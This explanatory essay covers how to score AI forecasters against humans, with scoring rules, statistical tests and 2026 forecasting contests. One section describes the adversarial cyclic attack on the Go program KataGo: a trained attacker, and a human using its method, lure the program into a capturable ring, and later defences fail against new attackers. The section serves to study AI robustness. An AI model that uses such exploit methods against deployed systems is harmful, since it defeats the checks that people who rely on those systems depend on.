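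### Whether a human forecast still adds anything

The practical test of efficiency is a regression, a statistical method for finding how much each of several inputs contributes to predicting a result. Collect questions that both the AI and a person have answered, and fit

outcome = a + b × (AI's forecast) + c × (person's forecast) + error.

If the AI is efficient relative to the person, then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, apart from chance variation. If a differs from 0 or b differs from 1 by more than chance, people can correct the AI using its own record. If c is above 0 by more than chance, the person's forecast contains something the AI has missed. Economists call this a test of forecast encompassing.

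The test can find an error that a check of the AI's calibration would miss. Say an AI gives a 60% chance to each of 200 events, and 120 of them happen. Its calibration on them is perfect. A person forecasts the same events, with these results:

| Person's forecast | AI's forecast | Events | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 100 | 50 |
| 70% | 60% | 100 | 70 |

The AI scores 0.24 and the person 0.25, so comparing their scores alone would favour the AI. But for every 10 points higher the person's forecast is, the events happen 5 percentage points more often, so c is 0.5. Someone who used both forecasts would predict 50% for the first group and 70% for the second, and would score 0.23.

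The person has to record her forecast at the same time as the AI and before she sees the AI's forecast. Otherwise, c may reflect copying or news that came out after the AI made its forecast. A correction that fits old questions also needs to be tested on new ones, because if enough corrections are tried, one will fit by luck. A c near zero means only that this person's forecasts add nothing to the AI's. Another person's forecasts might, as might a simple fact such as the subject of the question.

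Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, lists errors he can still spot in AI forecasters. They are sometimes overconfident, misapply the rules of probability, miss connections that other forecasters would make, or fail to read web pages that people can read. He thinks engineers can probably fix all of these, and that the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. For any particular supervisor, c is a fair measure of that need.

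### Go programs and the cyclic attack

A system may have predictable errors that don't appear in the record of its ordinary performance. The clearest case is in the board game Go, which programs have played far better than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The second program played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it came to win more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still played Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

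It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo continually estimates its chance of winning, and in these games the estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. A person who knew the trick could see the ring forming and tell that the estimate was much too high. An efficient system would not make such a predictable error. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the games and then used the method himself, without a computer's help, to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

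Letting KataGo search for longer helped only somewhat. When it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 36 of 50 games. KataGo's developer then added ring positions to a small share of its training games, and the original attacker stopped winning. After more training against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

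*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly, and new attackers beat all three.

| Defence | Result against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo's own method) | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Lost 81% at 512 positions and 42% at 65,536, to two different attackers |
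| A different type of neural network | Lost 78% at 65,536 positions |

Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the second defence won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one known attack was also easy. But each defence worked against the rings in its training games and much less well against rings of another shape, although Tseng and colleagues judged the new shapes no harder for a human to handle.

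KataGo had been public since 2019, and many strong players had studied their games with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. For about three years, KataGo might have seemed efficient relative to every human player because nobody had looked for its errors in the right way. The claim that nobody can predict a system's errors is justified only if people have searched for them, preferably with a copy of the system and a program to help.

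How much this matters for forecasting depends on who chooses the questions. Rare blind spots will barely reduce a weather model's accuracy, because nobody chooses the weather to exploit the model's overconfidence. A fraudster who can query a bank's fraud detector is much more like the Go attacker, and so is anyone who words a question to get a particular answer.

### Forecasts of AI's own progress

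Unlike the blind spots in Go, errors about the speed of AI progress show up in ordinary forecasts, and many of them are underestimates. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, recalls that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In November a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

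*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) collects many similar forecasting errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel predicted a lower score. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

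Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts think misses like these may amount to only one miss, which would be weak evidence of a bias that anyone could correct by expecting faster progress. Events given a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, and measures of AI progress rise together. If progress between 2022 and 2026 was simply faster than anyone could have known, forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue would all have been too low for the same reason. Twenty forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information on the forecasters' average bias as 1.2 independent forecasts would. Even the two Millennium results are linked, because OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours of related work by two mathematicians, one of whom, Levent Alpöge, later proved the Riemann hypothesis.

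The rival explanation is that the forecasters' method fails on this subject. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which works badly if steady growth in computing power keeps producing things that have never happened before. A single surprise would explain the forecasts made before it, but explains the later ones less well. By the summer of 2026, forecasters had already seen several years of unexpectedly fast progress, and they still said 5%. Todd also reports that his own forecasts improved after the end of 2025, once he stopped assuming that the recent faster trend would fade. Both facts favour a correctable bias, though Todd is judging his own record over less than a year.

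Other groups of forecasters did not share the bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports median forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
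| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They were nearly exact on FrontierMath, the benchmark on which Todd's panel was much too low, even though they forecast months earlier. Somebody with both sets of forecasts could have corrected the panel's. Forecasts can also be too high. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events have moved at 70–90% of the speed predicted in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an expert survey from six years earlier and found the experts' expectations about right overall. "Superforecasters' estimates of AI capabilities have been too low since about 2022" is therefore a better rule than "forecasts about AI are too low", but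 a forecaster who uses it still has to assume that the pattern will continue.

Some low forecasts were not mistakes, so anyone who scores old forecasts has to check what would have counted as a yes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027. The question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. The 2026 proofs therefore came too late to count by 2027. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median.

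Even if the systems that Alexander consulted about a treaty underestimate AI progress, it isn't clear whether their treaty forecasts are too high or too low, since faster progress could make a treaty more or less likely. He asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute whether telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress would correct for the underestimate. They said that, given this instruction, the forecaster just gives higher numbers for every question about AI, without working out what fast progress would imply.

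### How much depends on the threshold

In a comment under the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that very little depends on efficiency. He took it to mean roughly "smarter in every way", but most arguments about advanced AI concern systems that are smarter than people in only some ways. He argued that neither the danger from such systems nor their economic value changes suddenly when the last human advantage disappears. Almost none of the effects people worry about require efficiency, though it would be enough to produce many of them. He thought efficiency fundamentally marked only how hard it would be for humans to do anything useful.

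According to a reply under the entry, efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but it is a quick answer to people who say that a very capable AI would believe something foolish when a human can easily think of something better. The reply also says that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain hardly matters, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess. The Go results undermine this last point, because KataGo is superhuman at Go and people who know about the rings can still predict its errors.

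Christiano is probably right about danger, since a system could do great harm even if its errors about hail or village pharmacies were easy to predict. But his exception is the main issue for deference. As long as a system is inefficient relative to someone, that person can improve on its beliefs, and the fact that it is more accurate on average is no reason for her to stop trying.

### Whether very capable systems could stay inefficient

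One argument, also from the comments on the entry, is that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything, because it would not knowingly keep a bias and would be better than humans at every task, including predicting its own errors. So it would already have found and removed any bias that humans could find. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. A system that is better on average at predicting its errors may still miss one that a particular person can see, either because she has a fact it lacks or because she has searched where it hasn't.

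For less extreme systems, whether anyone can predict the errors depends on the kind of error. General overconfidence is easy to notice and fix. If a system's 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time, it can lower them, and it would be strange for a system that could run a company to keep making such a simple mistake. Many very successful people are poorly calibrated, which suggests that a system could also do a great deal without good calibration. But because the fix is so easy, a capable system would need some reason not to make it. One possible reason is that training away the overconfidence would damage other abilities.

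Errors confined to one subject are more likely to last. Consider a medical system that estimates the chance of an abnormal blood test in patients with chest pain. For this or any other symptom, it could gather past cases, compare its estimates with the results and build a correction. But it would fail where results are hard for it to get and easy for people, as when a nurse can see at a glance how ill somebody looks. It could also overlook a pattern that a doctor would spot on a chart, such as errors that cluster in one age group. And it might never have checked its estimates on a question that seemed unimportant until a new disease made it urgent.

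## How to score one forecaster against another

The simplest way to compare two forecasters is to count how often each is right, treating any probability above 50% as a yes. This ignores how confident they were. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) describes a forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. She is right every time, but anyone who took her probabilities at face value would act almost as if each event were a coin toss. Counting right answers can also make a useless forecaster look good. If one patient in ten has a disease, a doctor who tells every patient they are healthy is right 90% of the time.

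### Rules that make honesty the best policy

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. If the score is simply the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, forecasters can expect to score higher by misreporting their beliefs. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, shows this with a fair die. Someone who knows that the chance of a six is about 17% can expect to score 0.72 by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%, and even more by saying 0%.

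A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect to do better by reporting a probability they don't believe. It is strictly proper if they always expect to do worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If you believe that an event has probability p but report q, your expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

You can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is your penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p.

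The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score below 0. The score is also strictly proper. On the die, a forecaster expects to score −0.45 by reporting honestly, −0.54 by saying 5%, and −0.50 by saying 30%.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a single forecast can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit. If a forecaster moves from 99% to 99.9%, her logarithmic penalty (using natural logarithms) falls by only 0.009 if she is right and rises by 2.3 if she is wrong. The choice of rule can therefore change the winner. If one forecaster gives 99.9% to each of 100 events, another gives 95%, and 98 of the events happen, the first has the lower average Brier penalty (0.0200 against 0.0205), but the second has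 the lower average logarithmic penalty (0.110 against 0.139).

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% every time | 0.0200 | −0.139 |
| 95% every time | 0.0205 | −0.110 |

Metaculus uses logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast rare, consequential events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

Published Brier scores also come in more than one form. Some software adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the usual figure, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains. The Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues introduced, is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. They first called the index strictly proper but withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute error, so forecasters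 do best by saying 0% or 100%. But Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with as few as ten independent questions, the best strategy is very close to reporting honest probabilities.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score can be split into parts that have different causes. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

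Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of the group's events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and b, the share of all events that happened, so it is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions.

Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100. A forecaster says 80% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 35 of them. She says 20% on the other 50, and it rains on 5. Her stated probabilities are 10 points too high in both groups, so her calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Rain fell on 70% of the days in one group and 10% in the other, each 30 points from the overall 40%, so her resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and her Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16.

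A rival who says 40% every day has no calibration error but also no resolution, and scores 0.24. The first forecaster can improve her score to 0.15 by lowering her forecasts by 10 points, a correction she can work out from her own record. The rival can't improve by adjusting his numbers, because he gives the same forecast on wet days and dry ones. When an AI beats a person, it therefore helps to know whether calibration or resolution accounts for the difference. A person who loses on calibration may be able to catch up by simple arithmetic, but one who loses on resolution needs better information or judgment. Both measures are unreliable when the groups are small, because luck inflates them.

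### One question, two forecasters

Suppose an AI gives an event an 80% chance and a person gives it 70%. Metaculus compares them with a head-to-head score, which is

100 × ln(AI's probability for what happened ÷ person's probability for what happened).

Positive scores favour the AI. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or +13.4. If it doesn't, the score is 100 × ln(0.2/0.3), or −40.5.

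| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Expected if the true chance is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Person's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Head-to-head score | +13.4 | −40.5 | −0.1 |

If the true chance is 75%, the two forecasts are equally good by the Brier score and almost equally good by the head-to-head score. Yet whether or not the event happens, one of the forecasters will appear to have won. Counting wins would also mislead, because the AI will win three times in four by a small margin and lose one time in four by a large margin.

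When there are more than two forecasters, Metaculus uses a peer score, the average of a forecaster's head-to-head scores against everyone else on the question. The peer scores on each question add up to zero, so they depend on who else took part. A score of +15 against weak forecasters may reflect less skill than a score of 0 against strong ones.

The choice of opponents and questions can change how forecasters rank. Partway through a 2024 tournament, Metaculus found that one of its bots ranked 40th by peer score against other bots but first by head-to-head score against a panel of professional forecasters. This was partly because of a question on whether the song "Rockstar" would win a music award. The bot gave it a 1% chance, it won, and the bot's peer score for that question was −383. The professionals had not forecast the question, so it didn't count in the head-to-head comparison.

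### When forecasters answer different questions

Question difficulty usually affects scores far more than forecaster skill does. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, analysed 12 versions of an AI forecasting system that each answered 400 questions five times. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions for only 2.7%. Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's on the same questions cancels out most of the variation due to difficulty.

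Sometimes no shared questions exist. ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, set up to compare AI systems with people, regularly asks for probabilities of future events. Its superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, acknowledge that GPT-4.5, then the best model on their leaderboard, had answered none of them. ForecastBench therefore adjusts the score on each question:

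adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For questions from prediction markets, a question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose Alice scores 0.10 on questions where the market scores 0.08, and Bob scores 0.18 on questions where the market scores 0.20. If the average difficulty is 0.14, Alice's adjusted score is 0.16 and Bob's is 0.12. Bob ranks higher because he beat the market and Alice didn't.

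Questions about temperatures or share prices, which ForecastBench generates from datasets, have no such market price. For these, ForecastBench fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and an error. This allows it to compare forecasters who answered different questions. If the superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.02 on one set of questions, and the old model beats a new one by 0.01 on another set, the superforecasters are an estimated 0.03 ahead of the new model. The estimate assumes that the old model was equally skilled both times, and it becomes less certain with each additional forecaster needed to connect the two being compared.

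Both methods assume that a forecaster's advantage is the same on hard questions as on easy ones. Dominus (2026) tested this assumption in *The Copier Line* on 423,396 forecasts of market questions and found it false. When the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. A forecaster with this pattern would improve their adjusted score by about 0.05, without becoming more skilled, if they moved from questions on which the market scores 0.05 to questions on which it scores 0.20.

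Part of this could be an artefact, because a question counts as "hard" when the market turns out to be wrong, which may be bad luck. Dominus also grouped the questions by how close the price was to 50%, which anyone could see beforehand. The average forecaster still did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. The difference between the groups nearest to and furthest from 50% was 0.035, but only 0.013 among the 90 entries that beat the market or scored too close to it to tell which was better. Correcting for which questions the superforecasters had answered changed their score by only 0.0006, so the assumption made little difference in that case, though it could matter for a less balanced set of questions.

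The adjustment still makes rankings much more accurate. In simulations by ForecastBench's developers, which Dominus cites, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings, against 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score. But published scores can drift, because the average difficulty changes as more questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Published scores are safe to compare only if they come from the same day.

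Scoring questions as soon as they resolve causes a different bias. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions asking whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. After a year, about two of the events will have happened, and no question can yet have resolved as "no". A forecaster who said 50% throughout will score better than one who correctly said 20% until the "no" answers arrive in the tenth year. Metaculus therefore excluded questions that resolved early from its analysis until their scheduled dates.

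### What a median does to a score

Many published human scores belong to the median of a group, and combining forecasts improves the score even if nobody in the group becomes more skilled. For a simple average, the improvement in the Brier score is exact:

average of the members' scores = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts.

The average forecast therefore can't score worse than the individual forecasts score on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. Murphy's system made five forecasts of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Their average was 57%, and the answer was no, so the average forecast scores 0.32, whereas the five forecasts score about 0.36 on average. The best of them, at 28%, scores 0.08, but nobody could have known in advance which would be best.

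A median has no such guarantee. If three people say 10%, 10% and 90% and the event happens, the median scores 0.81, worse than the members' average score of 0.54. In practice medians usually do well, and Metaculus finds that its community median beats most of its contributors.

Bots also benefit from combining forecasts. In a tournament in spring 2026, Metaculus scored bots against the median of ten professional forecasters. The top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. When a test compares one AI forecast with the median of a human crowd, part of the humans' lead comes from combining forecasts. A test should compare individuals if it measures individual skill, and let both sides combine forecasts if it measures the best available forecast.

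### How many questions a claim needs

Even a fair score may reflect luck. The number of questions needed to detect a real difference depends on the size of the difference, d, and on how much the gap between the two forecasters varies from question to question, which we can measure by its standard deviation, s. For a test that wrongly declares a winner 5% of the time when the forecasters are equal, and finds a true difference 80% of the time (its "power"), the number is about

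(2.8 × s ÷ d)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% error rate in a two-sided test, and 0.84, for the 80% power. To detect a Brier difference of 0.01 when s is 0.1, we need 28², or about 780, independent questions. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

These figures assume both forecasters answer the same questions. If they answer different ones, question difficulty no longer cancels out, and each would need to answer about 6,300 questions if each forecaster's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

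Real tournaments are much smaller. In spring 2026 the median of ten bots scored −1.25 against the professionals' median over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. With 99 questions, the tournament had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points, which is the difference between assigning 63% and 60% to the outcome that occurs. For the same chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points, it would have needed about 1,650 questions.

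### No significant difference is not a tie

A small test will usually find no significant difference between two forecasters, even if one is better. Karger and colleagues criticised an earlier study for this reason. The study found that a group of 12 language models rivalled a human crowd, but it used too few questions to show much about how closely the two were matched.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its tests of the hypothesis that they were equally accurate gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.41. A p-value of 0.41 means that, if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. It does not mean that they probably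 are equally accurate, because the data might fit a modest human lead just as well.

To demonstrate that two forecasters are equivalent, researchers start by assuming that they are not. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out larger differences in both directions. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within the margin.

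For the spring 2026 tournament, that interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8. Metaculus could have called the two teams equivalent if it had set a margin of 5 points in advance, but not with a margin of 3. It warned readers not to mistake the result for a tie. Only the lower end of the interval matters for testing whether the bots are nearly as good as the professionals. To show that the bots are better, the lower end would have to be above zero.

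Showing that two forecasters are equivalent takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. With a margin of 0.01 on the Brier score and a standard deviation of 0.1, two equally good forecasters need about 860 questions for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test.

### Correlated questions and lucky winners

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, which is rarely true of forecasting questions. In 2024 Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. A forecaster who was too worried about the disease could lose on nearly all of them because of that one mistake.

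Suppose 780 questions come in groups of 15, and the gap between two forecasters' scores on one question has a correlation of 0.3 with the gap on any other question in the same group. The questions then carry as much information as 150 independent ones. A researcher who treats all 780 as independent will declare a winner between two equally good forecasters about 39% of the time instead of 5%.

Metaculus reduces this problem by giving each question in a group of N related questions a weight of

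log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1).

Three related questions then count as 1.5 in total, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about 6. The formula is a rule of thumb, since the real correlation varies from group to group. Weighting can change the rankings a lot. One bot in the 2024 tournament had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, and weighting helped lift it from 13th place to 6th. Another fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

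Having many entrants also produces false winners. If 100 people each toss a fair coin five times, about three of them will get five heads. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots. If all of them had been exactly as good as the professionals, about four would still have beaten the professionals by a statistically significant margin through luck. The winner's score would also exaggerate its skill, because the best of 100 equally skilled forecasters scores, on average, 2.5 standard errors above its true level.

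One remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Two entries beat the market by the usual standard, but none did after a correction for the number of tests. Metaculus avoids the problem by making only one main comparison. It picks its bot team using questions the professionals didn't answer, then compares the two teams on questions both answered. Luck on the first set therefore doesn't inflate the bot team's score on the second.

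Researchers can also produce a false winner by trying several analyses. Metaculus recommends fixing the scoring rule, the weights and the test before any results arrive. In the example of the 99.9% and 95% forecasters, an analyst who waited for the outcomes could make either one win by choosing the scoring rule.

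## AI against the best human forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on questions about the next few months. Most of the evidence comes from three public contests: ForecastBench, Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments and the Metaculus Cup. The contests have different participants, questions and rules. The AI systems' clearest win came in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter.

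### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and reports of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due.

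ForecastBench compares AI with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. They forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. Dominus found that 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved by August 2026, and that these made up half of their overall score.

At first the superforecasters were clearly ahead. They beat every AI model in the original study by Karger and colleagues, and in October 2025 they still had a better Brier score than GPT-4.5 (0.081 against 0.101). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by Metaculus and others, reports those scores and cites a projection by ForecastBench's developers that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

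AI caught up a little earlier than that. In April 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. In May an AI system matched the superforecasters on dataset questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that a system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above them on market questions, and that several systems had probably matched them overall.

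Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. In the institute's tests of whether each system was as accurate as the humans, Cassi's system had the highest p-value, 0.41. Two systems from xAI had 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. These three values are not significant, but they give some reason to suspect that the humans were still ahead of those systems. The institute says that its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

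On dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute considers this less impressive than Cassi's result, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often things happen, tasks that suit language models.

The institute also warned that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. It does not appear to have published results from that round by early December.

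### FutureEval

In FutureEval, a team of people and a team of bots forecast the same questions. The people are Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. In spring 2026 the two teams shared 99 questions, on subjects ranging from petrol prices to whether March would be the warmest on record. According to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes of that time, and the Pros' forecasts were hidden from them. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten Pros and, separately, those of the top ten bots. It compared the two teams using head-to-head scores, on which a negative number means the Pros did better.

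| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave a 60% probability to what happened, the bots typically gave it about 49%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%.

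*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which was used to calculate the interval in the table. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. The spring result fell within an equivalence margin of 5 points, but the summer result narrowly missed it because its 90% interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0. The change between the two seasons could easily be luck (p = 0.784).

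The Pros' lead shrank by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and early 2026. The underlying models had improved, and so had the scaffolding, the software that takes a model through the steps of researching and forecasting a question. In fall 2025, the five best bots with scaffolding beat the same kind of model without it by 5 to 11 points per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that this advantage equals about nine months of improvement in the models themselves. In spring 2026, none of Metaculus's own simple bots finished in the top ten for the first time.

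Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the summer, Pros took six of the top ten places and four beat every bot, even though some bots must have been very lucky, since there were 274 of them. But the spring rules let the Pros see and discuss one another's forecasts, so each Pro could draw on the work of nine others.

### The Metaculus Cup

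The Metaculus Cup is an open competition in which hundreds of people and bots forecast about fifty questions over four months. Entrants earn more points the closer their forecasts are to the right answer and the longer they stay close. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. In early July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup.

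A bot won the competition on 5 September. AIs also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times, with people third and fourth. The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Rankings in the Cup depend heavily on luck. Only two of the people who finished in the top ten in spring were in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Telling the Future describes such results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

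A bot's rank in a large field can also overstate its skill when most entrants answer few questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, most of whom answered few questions. That would put it in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026), so it cannot yet confirm the summer result.

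### Why the three results differ

| | ForecastBench | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human side | Median of 39 superforecasters | Team of ten Pros | Anyone who enters |
| When the people forecast | July 2024 | Each season | Each season |
| Same questions for people and AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| What counts | One forecast | The forecast at closing time | Accuracy throughout |
| AI result in 2026 | About level | Slightly behind, not significantly | First, second and fifth |

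The Cup's scoring favours entrants who keep every forecast up to date for four months, which is tedious for people but easy for a program. Telling the Future describes Preseen's system as thorough. For one question, the system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Telling the Future suggests that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week.

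The type of question may matter too. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, whereas FutureEval also has numeric and multiple-choice ones. In spring 2026 the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions, but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so these differences may not last.

FutureEval is the best designed of the three for comparing AI with the best humans. Both sides answer the same questions under similar conditions, the human forecasters have strong records, and Metaculus chooses the bot team using other questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) says that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional forecasting questions. FutureEval supports rough equality, but the evidence that AI forecasters beat top humans comes mainly from the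 Cup, which many of the best human forecasters may not have entered.

### Is the human baseline out of date?

A week after the announcement of likely parity, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench was comparing improving machines with a "frozen" group of humans. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and Good Judgment cited randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

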